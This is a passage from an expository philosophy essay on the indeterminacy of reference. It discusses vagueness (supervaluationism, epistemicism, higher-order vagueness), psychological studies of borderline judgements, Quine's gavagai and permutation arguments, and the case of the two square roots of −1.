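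Field raises a different difficulty in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. We have explained "definitely" in terms of acceptable sharpenings, but we have not said which sharpenings are acceptable. Someone could insist that only one interpretation of "rich" is acceptable, the one that assigns it to the rich people. "Definitely" would then add nothing, and there would be no indeterminacy. To rule this out, we seem to have to say that an interpretation is acceptable as long as it is not definitely wrong, which uses the word we were trying to explain. Field thinks this circle is unavoidable if we want to define "definitely" in other terms. But we cannot define "not" in other terms either, and we understand it perfectly well.

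### Borderline cases of borderline cases

The three sharpenings in the table were a simplification. Suppose instead that any cut-off from 10,000 to 20,000 hairs is acceptable. A man with 9,999 hairs is then definitely bald, and a man with 10,000 hairs is a borderline case. It is hard to believe that one hair separates the definitely bald from the borderline cases, for the same reason that we doubted one hair could separate the bald from the rest. We could construct a second sorites using "definitely bald" in place of "bald".

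Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness. Fine solves it by letting the range of acceptable cut-offs be vague as well. We might take it to run from 10,000 to 20,000 hairs, or equally well from 9,000 to 21,000. A man with 9,500 hairs is definitely bald on the narrower range and a borderline case on the wider one, so it is indefinite whether he is definitely bald. The same question arises about which ranges we may choose, and so on at each higher level. It seems unnatural to stop at any particular level, although Fine remarks that our intuitions run out after the second or third. He says that if the levels never end, then what our words mean is itself an intrinsically vague fact.

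Local indeterminacy therefore has no sharp boundary. But this gives us no reason to doubt that a hairless man is bald, because no range of cut-offs that anyone would accept, at any level, includes one that makes him a borderline case.

Eklund thinks that higher-order vagueness distinguishes "bald" from both "nice1" and "mass". With "nice1" we know exactly where the indeterminacy begins and ends, since it is settled whether the term applies to 12 and 16, and open whether it applies to the three numbers between them. He also distinguishes "nice1" from "mass" by the cause of the indeterminacy. Whoever introduced "nice1" did not say enough to fix its reference, whereas nothing in the world fitted everything the Newtonians said about mass.

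Fine later became dissatisfied with supervaluationism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* discusses his 2020 book, in which he argues against the possibility of a single borderline case. On his new view, we can never deny that Harry is either bald or not bald. We can deny only the combined claim that every man in a series is either bald or not bald. He calls this indeterminacy "global", meaning that it belongs to a whole range of cases of one word, such as "bald". It is still local in the sense that contrasts with Quine's claim about every word, since the men at either end of the series can be clearly bald and clearly not bald.

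### Williamson's argument for hidden boundaries

Epistemicism, Williamson's view that vague words have hidden boundaries, implies that there is a largest number of hairs a man can have and still be bald. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, liken this to choosing one of the supervaluationist's sharpenings and declaring it the correct one. They add that, according to epistemicists, we could never discover which sharpening is correct, because a heap with one grain more than the minimum looks exactly like a heap with one grain fewer, and we have no other evidence.

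If Williamson is right, vague words offer no local indeterminacy from which to argue for the global kind. Field sets out Williamson's argument as follows, with Joe, his moderately well-off man, as the example:

1. Joe is rich or Joe is not rich.
2. If Joe is rich, then it is a determinate fact that Joe is rich.
3. If Joe is not rich, then it is a determinate fact that Joe is not rich.
4. So either it is a determinate fact that Joe is rich, or it is a determinate fact that he is not.

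The same argument works for words other than "rich". Field notes that we could use it to argue that there is a fact about whether chocolate ice cream is better than coffee, or about whether people before Newton used "heavier than" for mass or for weight. We could also apply it to "'gavagai' is true of rabbits", so if the argument is sound, it rules out Quine's indeterminacy as well as the indeterminacy of "bald".

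Epistemicists sometimes accuse their opponents of verificationism, the view that a question has no answer if no evidence could settle it. Field replies that the distinction between what we cannot verify and what is not a factual matter is important in science, and that the epistemicists are the ones who blur it. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no measurement could reveal whether two distant events were simultaneous in an absolute sense, but Lorentz thought there was a fact about it and Einstein thought there was not. Almost everyone regards this as a real disagreement. Physicists have also disagreed about whether a particle has a definite position while somebody is measuring its momentum, though both sides accept that we could not discover the position. Field thinks the question of whether Joe is rich is nothing like these questions.

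Some epistemicists agree but think their view can explain the difference. They say the laws of physics prevent us from knowing about the hidden position, whereas it is conceptually impossible to know whether Joe is rich. Field asks what is supposed to be impossible. We could certainly learn that Joe is rich if he turned out to have billions in Swiss bank accounts. Everyone agrees that it is conceptually impossible to know whether he is rich given that he is a borderline case, because that follows from what "borderline" means. The remaining claim is that nobody could know whether a man with exactly Joe's finances is rich. But an epistemicist thinks there is a fact about this, and so ought to regard our inability to detect it as a limitation of ours, like poor eyesight.

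This makes epistemicism look implausible, but it does not show which step of the argument is wrong. A supervaluationist can reject step 2, step 3, or both. If "it is a determinate fact that" adds nothing to the sentence after it, steps 2 and 3 are trivial, and the conclusion repeats step 1. If the phrase means "definitely", step 2 has the same form as "if Harry is bald, then he is definitely bald", which we have already seen is not true. The argument seems compelling because it is easy to take the phrase in the weak sense when judging the premises and in the strong sense when reading the conclusion.

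Field also considers giving up step 1. But then we could not freely use ordinary logic with any word that might be vague, which is nearly every word, perhaps including the words we use to discuss vagueness. And somebody who declines to assert step 1 has not thereby said that Joe is a borderline case, since people also decline to assert things when they lack information. To say that he is borderline, they would need a word like "definitely" as well.

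It is still puzzling how someone could accept that Joe is either rich or not rich while thinking it misguided to wonder which. Field's solution concerns degrees of belief. A sensible person is certain that a tossed coin hidden under a cup landed heads or tails, and is half confident of each. Field suggests that someone who is sure Joe is a borderline case can be just as certain that he is rich or not rich, yet have no confidence that he is rich and none that he is not. An epistemicist would presumably treat Joe like the coin. So Field and the epistemicist disagree about what we should believe about borderline cases, as well as about the facts.

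### Vagueness in the world and vagueness as indecision

Others accept that there is no fact about the borderline cases but attribute this to the world rather than to our words. A cloud has no exact edge, and perhaps "that cloud" determinately refers to one fuzzy object. If this account worked in general, vague words would have determinate content about indeterminate things.

Eklund argues that fuzzy objects would not remove the indeterminacy from our words. We could have used "cloud" slightly differently, so that some droplets whose membership is now doubtful would have definitely belonged to the cloud. The word would still have been vague, but it would have applied to slightly different fuzzy objects. If our clouds exist, it is hard to see why these other objects would not. As we imagine uses of "cloud" closer and closer to our own, it eventually becomes unclear whether the fuzzy objects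 they apply to are the ones we call clouds. So our word again has several candidate referents.

Fine allows that the thing described may sometimes itself be vague. For example, if you press your hand against your eyes, you "see stars". He thinks "I see many stars" could be either a vague description of a precise experience or a precise description of a vague one. If the experience itself is vague, he thinks "either I see many stars or I don't" would not be true. This would be different from the vagueness of "bald", and supervaluationism would not apply to it.

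John MacFarlane argues in *Vagueness as Indecision* (2016) that vagueness is literally a kind of indecision. He models his account on Allan Gibbard's theory of moral judgements, on which judging that one ought to do something is partly planning to do it. For MacFarlane, when we call an apple large, we express a belief about its size together with a plan about where to draw the line for "large". A shopper can know the exact size of every apple and still be undecided about whether a middling one counts as large. The shopper has nothing left to investigate, because no information about the apple is missing.

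Supervaluationism explains fairly well why it is misguided to wonder whether Harry is bald. It also gives no reason to expect indeterminacy in cases that speakers have decided, such as the hairless man. It fits "mass" less easily, since the Newtonians were not hesitating between two quantities. At most, they had not planned what to say if the two differed.

### How people judge borderline cases

These theories are partly about what speakers do with vague words, so experiments might help to choose between them. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked thirty Princeton students to judge, for 540 pairs of words such as "apple" and "fruit", whether the first was a member of the second. The students judged the same pairs again in a separate session. Another group of 24 rated how typical each item was of its category.

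The students agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers about typical members (a chair is furniture) and unrelated items (a cucumber is not). They disagreed with one another and often contradicted themselves about items of middling typicality, such as whether bookends are furniture. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* reports that they changed their answers about borderline items up to 22 percent of the time. It also describes similar work by James Hampton, whose subjects only just counted sinks as kitchen utensils and only just excluded sponges, with no obvious break between members and non-members.

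McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries. This is reasonable as a claim about how people classify things, but an epistemicist can accept all the data. If "furniture" had a hidden boundary and people had to guess which side bookends fell on, they would still change their minds about bookends and not about chairs.

An earlier study by Nicolao Bonini and colleagues (1999) has the same difficulty. They asked some Italian speakers for the lowest height at which a man is tall, and others for the greatest height at which he is not tall. According to Alxatib and Pelletier, the answers averaged about 180 cm for "tall" and about 162 cm for "not tall", a gap of about 18 cm. Bonini and colleagues took this as support for epistemicism, because they thought that people assume there is a boundary, do not know where it is, and would rather leave a case out than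 misclassify it. But a supervaluationist would also expect a gap, covering the heights at which a man is neither definitely tall nor definitely not tall.

Alxatib and Pelletier tried to do better by asking about contradictions. They showed 76 students in Canada a picture of a police line-up of five men, who were 5′4″, 5′7″, 5′11″, 6′2″ and 6′6″ tall. For each man, the students marked four statements "true", "false" or "can't tell", in an order that varied from one student to another. They gave these answers about the man of 5′11″:

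| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

Two-thirds of the students rejected "he is not tall", but fewer than half accepted "he is tall". Alxatib and Pelletier see this as support for theories on which borderline sentences are neither true nor false, because on these theories a person can reject a sentence without accepting its negation. Few students chose "can't tell", which counts somewhat against epistemicism, because people who thought there was a hidden fact would have had good reason to choose that answer.

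The answers about "tall and not tall" are awkward for both views. Epistemicists count the statement as false, and so do supervaluationists, because it is false on every sharpening. Yet more students called it true than false. Alxatib and Pelletier explain this by suggesting that "tall" can mean either tall on every sharpening or tall on at least one, and that hearers take the stronger meaning unless it makes the statement impossible. "Tall and not tall" could not be true of anyone on the stronger meaning, so hearers take the weaker one, and the statement then describes borderline cases rather well.

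The suggestion fits the eleven students who called "tall and not tall" true after calling each half false, but they were only a third of the 34 who accepted the contradiction. More than half of the 34 had called one half true and the other false. The stronger meaning does not explain their answers, because it should make both halves false of a borderline man. And if supervaluationists may add a second meaning for "tall", epistemicists should be allowed an extra assumption too. Ripley, who has also studied people's acceptance of contradictions about borderline cases, asks what each theory would have to add to predict his results. He thinks two theories do better than the others but calls his conclusions tentative.

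So we can accept that people are quite relaxed about borderline cases without accepting supervaluationism. Fine's claim was about when vague sentences are true, not about how people answer questionnaires. People can misjudge whether a vague sentence is true, especially one as strange as "he is tall and not tall".

### Different people's concepts

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) used words from two domains to collect people's judgements of how similar things are and what features they have. They grouped people who gave similar answers and estimated how many such groups the whole population contains. They found at least ten to thirty variants of meaning for even common nouns, though people tended to believe, wrongly, that others shared their variant. *Everyone knows what science is…until you ask* reports similar variation in the concept of science. Scientists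 and members of the public rated descriptions of science on a scale from 1 to 7. They disagreed within each group as well as between the groups, although nearly everyone accepted that science is like detective work.

Such findings show variation between people, which is different from indeterminacy in a person's concept. Suppose that thirty people each have an exact rule for "bald", and that no two of the rules are the same. They will disagree about Harry, but none of them has an indeterminate concept. The English word might still be indeterminate, if its meaning depends on how all thirty use it and nothing favours one person's rule over another's. To find indeterminacy in one person's concept, we would have to look at that person's own use of it. McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment is more relevant because participants changed their answers between sessions, though someone might have had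 one exact rule in the first session and another in the second.

Agreement about a concept doesn't show that its content is determinate either. Newtonian physicists agreed on how to measure mass and on the laws it obeyed, and a survey would have found hardly any variation in their concept of mass.

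## Quine's claim that all reference is indeterminate

Unlike the arguments about vagueness, Quine's argument applies to clear cases as much as to borderline ones. It starts from a question about translation.

### Translating an unknown language

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) asks what a linguist could learn about a language that nobody has translated before, with no interpreter and no related language. The linguist can watch what happens around the speakers, listen to them, and try out sentences on them. Watching is enough to suggest "Rabbit" as a translation of "Gavagai".

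To test it, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in various situations and see whether people agree, which requires knowing their words for "yes" and "no". Suppose they answer with "evet" or "yok". The linguist can repeat people's remarks back to them, and if they mostly respond with "evet", it probably means "yes".

Quine defines the stimulus meaning of a sentence, for a given speaker, as the sensory stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it, together with those that would prompt dissent. He uses stimulations rather than rabbits in the definition because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt assent too. "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" either have roughly the same stimulus meaning or they don't, so he treats the linguist's translation of the sentence as an ordinary hypothesis that may be right or wrong. He thinks the linguist can also identify words for "not", "and" and "or", for instance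 by noticing that adding the word for "not" turns a sentence people accept into one they reject.

The difficulty arises when we treat "gavagai" as a term that can occur in longer sentences. We can't tell from the stimulus meaning of the whole sentence whether the term is true of rabbits, undetached rabbit parts or rabbit stages (time-slices of rabbits). Quine adds that it might instead name a single scattered object made up of all rabbits, or the property of rabbithood.

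Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part and a stage of it. The linguist could point to the nose and then to the tail and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" If the speaker says yes, gavagais seem not to be parts. But the linguist must first decide which native expression means "is the same as". If the expression they choose actually means "is part of the same animal as", the speaker should say yes even if gavagais are parts.

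In practice linguists would choose "rabbit", because short words tend to stand for conspicuous whole things. Quine accepts this as a working rule but denies that it is a law of speech that could make one translation correct.

### Terms and whole sentences

The rabbit example supports the inscrutability of reference, the claim that nothing settles which things a speaker's terms refer to. Quine also holds a stronger thesis, the indeterminacy of translation. Two manuals for translating a language could each fit everything its speakers are disposed to say, yet translate the same sentence in ways that are not equivalent in any sense. One translation might even be true and the other false, as long as no stimulation would encourage anyone to assent to either. He expects translators to have the most freedom with theoretical sentences such as "Neutrinos lack mass", which are far from anything we can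 observe.

Quine gives no example of two such manuals. He explains that constructing a second one would take as much work as the first, and he thinks it must be possible because a linguist can check so few sentences directly. This is a weak argument, because sentences are connected in so many ways that a rival manual might always go wrong somewhere. But the inscrutability of reference doesn't depend on the stronger thesis, since "there is a rabbit" and "there is an undetached rabbit part" are true in the same situations.

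Quine argues that even somebody who grew up speaking both languages can't settle which translation is right, because another bilingual could pair the sentences differently and still speak each language in exactly the same way. Physicists also have to choose between theories that fit the evidence, and nobody concludes that physics is about nothing. Quine thinks translation is different because we judge a sentence of physics from within a theory we already accept, whereas we wonder what a foreigner's remark means without having accepted any particular translation manual.

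That answer describes our habits, and it is not obvious that a difference in habits could show that there are facts in physics but not in translation. Quine's real reason is his view that meaning can be fixed only by people's dispositions to respond to publicly observable things. A philosopher who thinks something else also helps to fix meaning can say that one of two translation manuals is wrong even though both fit all the behaviour.

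### White rabbits, ears and counting

Quine shows how to adjust "is the same as", but he doesn't prove that similar adjustments will work for every sentence. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor looked for sentences where the adjustments fail. Williams examines their objections by working out in detail what the other words would have to mean.

Sentences that count rabbits can stay true when we reinterpret "rabbit" as true of momentary stages. Suppose one rabbit, Mopsy, spends Tuesday in a hutch. "There is exactly one rabbit in the hutch" is true on this interpretation, even though infinitely many stages are in the hutch that day. The sentence means that there is a rabbit in the hutch and that every rabbit there is the same as it. We have already reinterpreted "is the same as" to mean "is a stage of the same animal as", and all the stages in the hutch belong to Mopsy.

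Evans's best-known objection concerns adjectives. Suppose "rabbit" is true of undetached rabbit parts, and consider a brown rabbit with a white foot. The foot is a white rabbit part, so if "white" has its usual meaning, "there is a white rabbit" is true even though the rabbit is brown. We could let "white" be true only of parts of white rabbits, but then it would not be true of white houses. If we let it be true of the parts of any white thing, it is true of the parts of the white foot, which are also rabbit parts, so the sentence is true again.

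Williams answers that what "white" is true of can depend on what we are talking about. In a conversation about rabbits, "white" is true of a part if the whole rabbit is white on the outside, and in a conversation about feet, it is true of a part if the whole foot is white on the outside. So the white foot makes it true that there is a white foot, but not that there is a white rabbit.

Some philosophers need a similar device for independent reasons, which makes this one look less like a trick. They hold that ordinary objects are momentary stages, which persist by being suitably related to earlier and later stages. If a sculptor made a statue 35 years ago from a lump of clay that was already millions of years old, then on this view the present stage of the statue is also the present stage of the lump. Whether that stage is 35 years old has to depend on whether we are speaking of it as a statue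 or as clay.

Fodor's objection is harder to answer. Every part of a rabbit's ear is also part of a rabbit, so if "rabbit" is true of rabbit parts and "ear" is true of ear parts, then "something is both a rabbit and an ear" is true. Speakers would certainly reject that sentence. Williams admits that this is a serious problem for the parts reading, although he doesn't think it decisive. The stages reading avoids the problem, because the corresponding sentence is "something is both a statue and a lump of clay", which we can accept without much discomfort.

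Williams concludes that, for a fairly rich fragment of English, we can take "rabbit" to be true of either momentary stages or whole rabbits stretched out through time, and both choices fit equally well with what speakers accept. He thinks this is not very counterintuitive. We know a lot about what we are talking about, but introspection doesn't reveal whether rabbits are momentary.

This is less than Quine claimed. The result assumes that rabbits have a temporal part for every moment of their lives, which many philosophers deny. If there are no such parts, interpreting "rabbit" as true of them would make "there is a rabbit" always false. The result also applies only to terms for things that last through time. It gives no reason to think that "seven" is indeterminate, since the number seven has no temporal parts.

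### Swapping London and Sydney

The permutation argument applies to every referring term and includes a proof that the adjustments always work. Quine, Davidson and others gave versions of it, and Hilary Putnam made it well known in 1981.

We start with the ordinary interpretation of English, on which "London" refers to London and "is in Europe" is true of the things in Europe. We then give each thing a counterpart: London's is Sydney, Sydney's is London, and everything else is its own counterpart. On the new interpretation, each name refers to the counterpart of its old referent, and each predicate is true of the counterparts of the things it was true of before.

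"London" now refers to Sydney. "Is in Europe" used to be true of London, Paris and Rome, among other things, so it is now true of Sydney, Paris and Rome, but not of London. "London is in Europe" is still true, because "is in Europe" is now true of Sydney. We have changed only what the words stand for.

| Sentence | What makes it true or false before the swap | What makes it true or false after the swap | Result |
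|---|---|---|---|
| London is in Europe | London is in Europe | Sydney is the image of something in Europe | True both times |
| Sydney is in Europe | Sydney is not in Europe | London is not the image of anything in Europe | False both times |
| London is north of Sydney | London is north of Sydney | Sydney and London are the images of two things, the first north of the second | True both times |
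| Some city is not in Europe | Sydney, for example | London, for example | True both times |

The result holds whichever things we swap. Let φ be any permutation, that is, any rule that gives each thing exactly one image, so that everything is the image of exactly one thing. If a name n referred to a thing a, it now refers to φ(a). A predicate F is now true of exactly the images of the things it was true of before. Since φ(a) is the image of a alone, F is now true of φ(a) if and only if it was true of a. So "n is F" has the same truth-value as before.

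The same reasoning works for predicates that relate several things. "Not", "and" and "or" need no adjustment, because they depend only on the truth-values of the sentences they apply to. "Some" and "every" need none either, because a permutation doesn't add or remove anything. We could even choose a permutation that maps everything to something else, so that no name keeps its old referent.

### Keeping the truth-conditions

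Someone might object that the swap changes what "London is in Europe" means, since two sentences can have the same truth-value and differ greatly in meaning. In a possible situation where London is in Africa, the sentence is false on the ordinary interpretation. But if we have reinterpreted "is in Europe" using a fixed list (Sydney, Paris, Rome and so on), the sentence is still true there, because Sydney is on the list.

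The remedy is to use a different list for each possible situation, so that "is in Europe" is true of the images of whatever is in Europe in that situation. In a situation where London is in Africa, Sydney is not on the list, so the sentence is false, as it should be. The swap then preserves the sentence's truth-conditions (the possible situations in which it is true) as well as its actual truth-value.

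Williams proves this for a language much closer to English than the one in our example. It can contain tenses, adverbs, words such as "necessarily", and words such as "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who is speaking and when. The permutation may also exchange things that exist now for things that no longer exist or never did. So if the argument shows that reference is inscrutable, it also shows that there is no fact about whether we are referring to anything that exists now.

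### The hidden premise

The mathematics shows only that many assignments of referents give every sentence the right truth-conditions. To conclude that no fact settles what "London" refers to, we need the further premise that only the truth or truth-conditions of whole sentences fix reference.

This premise is natural for interpretationists, who hold that what words mean depends on which interpretation of a language is best. Williams splits the premise into the claims that the evidence for an interpretation consists of facts about whole sentences and that the best interpretation is whichever fits this evidence. In *Eligibility and inscrutability*, Williams (2007) thinks the permutation argument threatens to refute interpretationism, because nobody can seriously maintain the argument's conclusion. He thinks the best reply is Lewis's, on which fit isn't all that matters and an interpretation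 is also better if it assigns words more natural referents.

One could also deny that the evidence concerns only whole sentences. People mostly use the word "London" because of their direct or indirect dealings with London, not Sydney, and perhaps this causal connection helps fix what the word refers to. This reply is weaker against the rabbit example than against the swap, because whenever a rabbit causes us to say something, a stage of the rabbit does too, and Williams notes that it is hard to find a causal relation that picks out one and not the other. But the rabbit example covers fewer terms than the swap.

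Another suggestion is that "London is in Europe" expresses a proposition that contains London itself. The swap would replace London with Sydney in that proposition, so it would not preserve what the sentence means. Williams thinks this doesn't solve the problem, because we would then have to explain why speakers believe the proposition containing London and not the one containing Sydney, although the two are true in the same situations.

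In *Radical Parochialism about Reference*, Gamester and Williams (2023) say that most current theories of what fixes meaning include something intended to block the argument for indeterminacy. But Gamester and Williams draw a different conclusion from the same mathematics. Even if "London" determinately refers to London, it also stands in some other relation to Sydney, and a theory that used this relation in place of reference would give each sentence the same truth-conditions as a theory that used reference. They argue that our preference for theories that use reference may reflect our own interests rather than the nature of language.

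### How Quine and Davidson accept the conclusion

Quine holds that talk of reference makes sense only from within a language. In English we can say that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. If we ask what "gavagai" refers to, we have to choose a manual first, and the answer is relative to that choice. (He extends the point to English speakers' own words, since we could translate a neighbour's remarks in a perverse way that fits everything the neighbour is disposed to say.)

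Davidson accepts even the conclusion of the permutation argument. As Williams (2012) explains in *Davidson on reference*, Davidson considers reference a theoretical construct whose only function is to help state the truth-conditions of sentences. He compares choosing an assignment of referents to choosing between Fahrenheit and centigrade. A room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit is at 20 degrees centigrade, and neither number is the real temperature. Similarly, two assignments that give "London" different referents can give sentences the same truth-conditions.

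The comparison with temperature scales shows the view is coherent, but makes it seem more ordinary than it is. Nobody thinks a room's temperature is really 20 rather than 68 independently of any scale, but nearly everybody thinks "London" refers to London and not to Sydney. Williams asks us to imagine holding up a red ball, jabbing a finger into it and saying "that red ball is shiny". If Davidson is right, "that red ball" could just as well refer to the Taj Mahal.

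Davidson's defenders can say that the sentence as a whole is still about the ball, in the sense that it could not be true unless the ball existed. This holds on every acceptable interpretation, because they all give the sentence the same truth-conditions. They can also go on saying "'London' refers to London". If we reinterpret "refers" along with everything else, it becomes true of the word "London" and the city of Sydney, and the sentence is still true. Williams thinks that these replies explain away some of our disbelief, but not all of it. People who understand that the claim is philosophical, and not about ordinary uses of "refers", still find it incredible. He counts this as a disadvantage that sufficient theoretical benefits could outweigh.

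Williams (2008) argues in *The price of inscrutability* that there is a worse problem, which concerns reasoning. Suppose we use the ordinary interpretation in the morning and the swapped one in the afternoon. Every sentence still has the right truth-conditions whenever anyone utters it. So if only truth-conditions matter, there is no fact about whether "London" keeps the same referent from one moment to the next.

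Suppose somebody reasons that London is in Europe and London is a capital, so some capital is in Europe. We count the argument as valid on the assumption that "London" refers to the same thing in both premises. Davidson could reply that the reasoning is safe even if it doesn't, since each sentence has its usual truth-conditions and true premises will never lead to a false conclusion. But then the argument's validity would no longer explain why the reasoning is safe. Williams concludes that good inference requires words to have stable referents, and that this is reason enough to reject inscrutability.

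### Whether the argument undermines itself

We can say that "gavagai" is indeterminate between two meanings only if those meanings are themselves distinct and well defined. McGinn, in *Difficulties with Indeterminacy*, infers that Quine's argument cannot show that meanings themselves are indeterminate, because it presupposes that they are determinate. Likewise, he says, we cannot ask whether a word refers determinately unless there are definite objects for it to refer to.

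Believers in inscrutability can agree that the candidate referents are definite. The two candidates for Newton's "mass" are definite quantities, and rabbits and rabbit stages can be just as definite. McGinn himself distinguishes indeterminate meanings from indeterminacy in which meaning a word expresses, and his objection is a good one against anyone who confuses the two. It has less force against Quine, who does not believe in meanings as objects and states his thesis in terms of translation manuals and behaviour.

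A more serious version of the worry concerns our own description of the swap. We used the words "London" and "Sydney" to describe it, but if the conclusion is true, nothing settles what we were referring to. As Williams points out, it would be peculiar if an argument convinced us of a conclusion that made the argument unintelligible to us.

But the permutation argument can be stated without identifying an intended interpretation, or even assuming that there is a unique one. For any assignment of referents that gives every sentence the right truth-conditions, there is another that does so equally well but gives "London" a different referent.

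Williams also gives an argument that doesn't start from an existing interpretation. It uses the logician Leon Henkin's method for constructing an interpretation that makes a given consistent set of sentences true. Williams illustrates the method with a theory that contains only "something is a dog" and "something is not a dog". We introduce the name "Fido" for a thing that is a dog and "Betsy" for a thing that is not. We can then let these names refer to any two objects, such as the numbers 0 and 1, and let "dog" be true of 0 but not of 1. This interpretation makes both sentences true, and we can construct it without asking what "dog" really applies to.

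Henkin's method works for any consistent theory in standard first-order logic, the logic of "some", "every", "not" and "and". Williams extends it to truth-conditions by applying it separately to each possible situation. The method is less general than the permutation argument because it fails for predicates such as "is rising". The temperature may be ninety and rising, but ninety is not rising, so whether "is rising" is true of something cannot depend only on which thing it is. Like the permutation argument, the method also needs the premise that reference is fixed only by the truth or truth-conditions of whole sentences. Without that premise, it gives us no reason to accept the numbers as referents.

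## The case that local indeterminacy leads to the global thesis

Many philosophers accept that Newton's "mass" was indeterminate but see no reason to say the same about "rabbit" or "London". A Quinean can argue that they have no right to stop there:

1. If a word refers to one thing and not another, some fact about its speakers or their surroundings makes this so.
2. If all such facts fit two candidates equally well, the word does not determinately refer to either.
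3. All such facts fit rest mass and relativistic mass equally well as referents of Newton's "mass".
4. So Newton's "mass" did not determinately refer to either quantity.
5. For every referring term, the same kinds of fact fit more than one candidate equally well.
6. So no term determinately refers to anything.

The first two premises are general, so the argument is more than a complaint about slippery slopes. If we protect "rabbit" by rejecting premise 1 and saying it is a basic fact that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, someone else could say it is a basic fact that "mass" referred to rest mass, and we would lose our reason for accepting indeterminacy there. So anyone who accepts the local case but resists the conclusion has to dispute premise 5. The permutation argument seems to support that premise, since it gives every term another candidate referent while preserving the truth-conditions of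 each sentence.

Ordinary vagueness also affects more than we might expect. Field remarks that it is indeterminate exactly which atoms are parts of the referent of "Clinton's body". Peter Unger's Problem of the Many generalises this. Suppose Mopsy the rabbit is shedding, and it is doubtful whether some of her hairs are still part of her. Then many slightly different collections of atoms are equally good candidates for being Mopsy, and nothing settles which of them her name refers to. McGee (2005), in *Inscrutability and its Discontents*, argues that this problem demonstrates the inscrutability of reference, as Quine's arguments do.

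If McGee is right, nearly every name for a physical thing is indeterminate, even when the thing is in plain view. But the candidates for what "Mopsy" refers to differ only by a few hairs or atoms. Vagueness alone can therefore make indeterminacy close to global in scope, without the distant candidates that make the swap of London and Sydney so hard to believe.

### The two square roots of −1

The isolated community that Field takes from Brandom's *The Significance of Complex Numbers for Frege's Philosophy of Mathematics* (1996) is an intermediate case. Its members call the two square roots of −1 "/" and "\\". We want to know which of their signs to translate as "i".

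Every complex number has the form a + bi, where a and b are real numbers. Swapping i and −i turns a + bi into a − bi. For example, (2 + i)(3 + i) = 5 + 5i, and after the swap we get (2 − i)(3 − i) = 5 − 5i, which is also true. The same holds for any equation, because the swap preserves sums and products. We can't do this with 1 and −1, because 1 is its own square and −1 is not.

We can't identify our i as the root we draw above the horizontal axis in diagrams, because that convention only determines which point on the page represents i. A community that drew its diagrams the other way up would have the same mathematics, so nothing favours translating "/" as "i" rather than "−i".

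The case of "i" is closer to Quine's than the case of "mass" is. If we switch "mass" from rest mass to relativistic mass, the momentum principle changes from false to true, but switching "i" from one root to the other changes no truth-value in the mathematics of either community. And nobody made a mistake about complex numbers that a better theory could correct. A defender of determinacy therefore can't say that indeterminacy arises only when a theory is false, or only when some sentence of the language lacks a truth-value.

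"i" still differs from "London" in an important way, because its two interpretations fit equally well due to a symmetry in the numbers themselves, which London and Sydney lack. When we swap i and −i, "plus" and "times" still relate the same numbers, and we only have to reinterpret other expressions that we define using i, such as "imaginary part". But swapping London and Sydney requires us to make "is in Europe" true of Sydney and false of London.

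### Chauvinism, and Leeds on our own terms

Field thinks it would be grossly chauvinistic to grant that "/" is indeterminate but insist that our own "i" is not. We would be claiming that we can single out one of the square roots of −1 but that other people who do the same mathematics cannot.

Stephen Leeds has a more principled reason for treating our own terms differently. As *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* reconstructs his position, it rests on a disquotational view of reference, on which a schema more or less defines reference for our own names:

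(R) If b exists, then "b" refers to b and to nothing else.

One instance is that if London exists, "London" refers to London and to nothing else. On this view, such instances are all there is to reference in our own language. We can talk about what other people's words refer to only relative to a translation into ours. No translation of the old phrase "heavier than" is best, so Leeds can make sense of calling it indeterminate. But we don't need to translate our own words, so he thinks it makes no sense to call them indeterminate.

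Leeds can partly answer the charge of chauvinism. He doesn't have to say that "i" has a better connection with its number than "/" has, and the other community can apply its own version of (R) to its own signs. But if he said that our word "refers" applies to "/" without settling which root "/" refers to, he would be admitting an indeterminacy in one of our own words. So Field takes him to hold that "refers" does not apply to foreign words at all until we choose a translation.

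Field replies by adding the foreign signs to our language. If the two communities reunite and their children grow up using all the symbols, "/ = i" is a sentence of the children's own language, and there is still no fact about whether it is true. The children don't need to translate either sign, so Leeds can't attribute the indeterminacy to translation.

Leeds might say that "/" belongs to a less than fully respectable part of the children's language, since he treats vague words similarly. According to Field, Leeds thinks that when we call "rich" indeterminate, we are excluding it from a "first class" part of our language, to which we apply (R), and noting that it has no best translation into that part. Field doubts that this can distinguish indeterminate words from determinate ones. A foreign word with a definite extension might also have several rough translations, none of them best, if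 its extension differs from that of every first-class word of ours.

Even if the proposal works, it doesn't protect "i" from indeterminacy. We could have a first-class language in which we can state that −1 has two square roots but have no name for either of them. There would be two equally good ways to translate "i" into that language, so "i" would be indeterminate by Leeds's own standard.

### How "refers" changes along with "i"

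We still have to explain how (R) can be true. If "i" refers to i and to nothing else, it seems to follow that there is a fact about which root it refers to.

Field avoids this by combining two ideas. The first is that the indeterminacy of one word can be linked to that of another. It is indeterminate which root "/" stands for, but "\\" must stand for the other. The second idea is that "refers" can also be indeterminate. Because we accept (R), any acceptable interpretation that makes "i" stand for a number also makes "refers" relate the sign "i" to that number alone.

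The roots can be called r and s, in either order. The table shows four sentences under the four possible assignments to "i" and "/".

| Sentence | "i" is r, "/" is r | "i" is r, "/" is s | "i" is s, "/" is r | "i" is s, "/" is s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i² = −1 | True | True | True | True | True |
| "i" refers to i | True | True | True | True | True |
| "/" refers to i | True | False | False | True | Neither |
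| Either "/" or "\\" refers to i | True | True | True | True | True |

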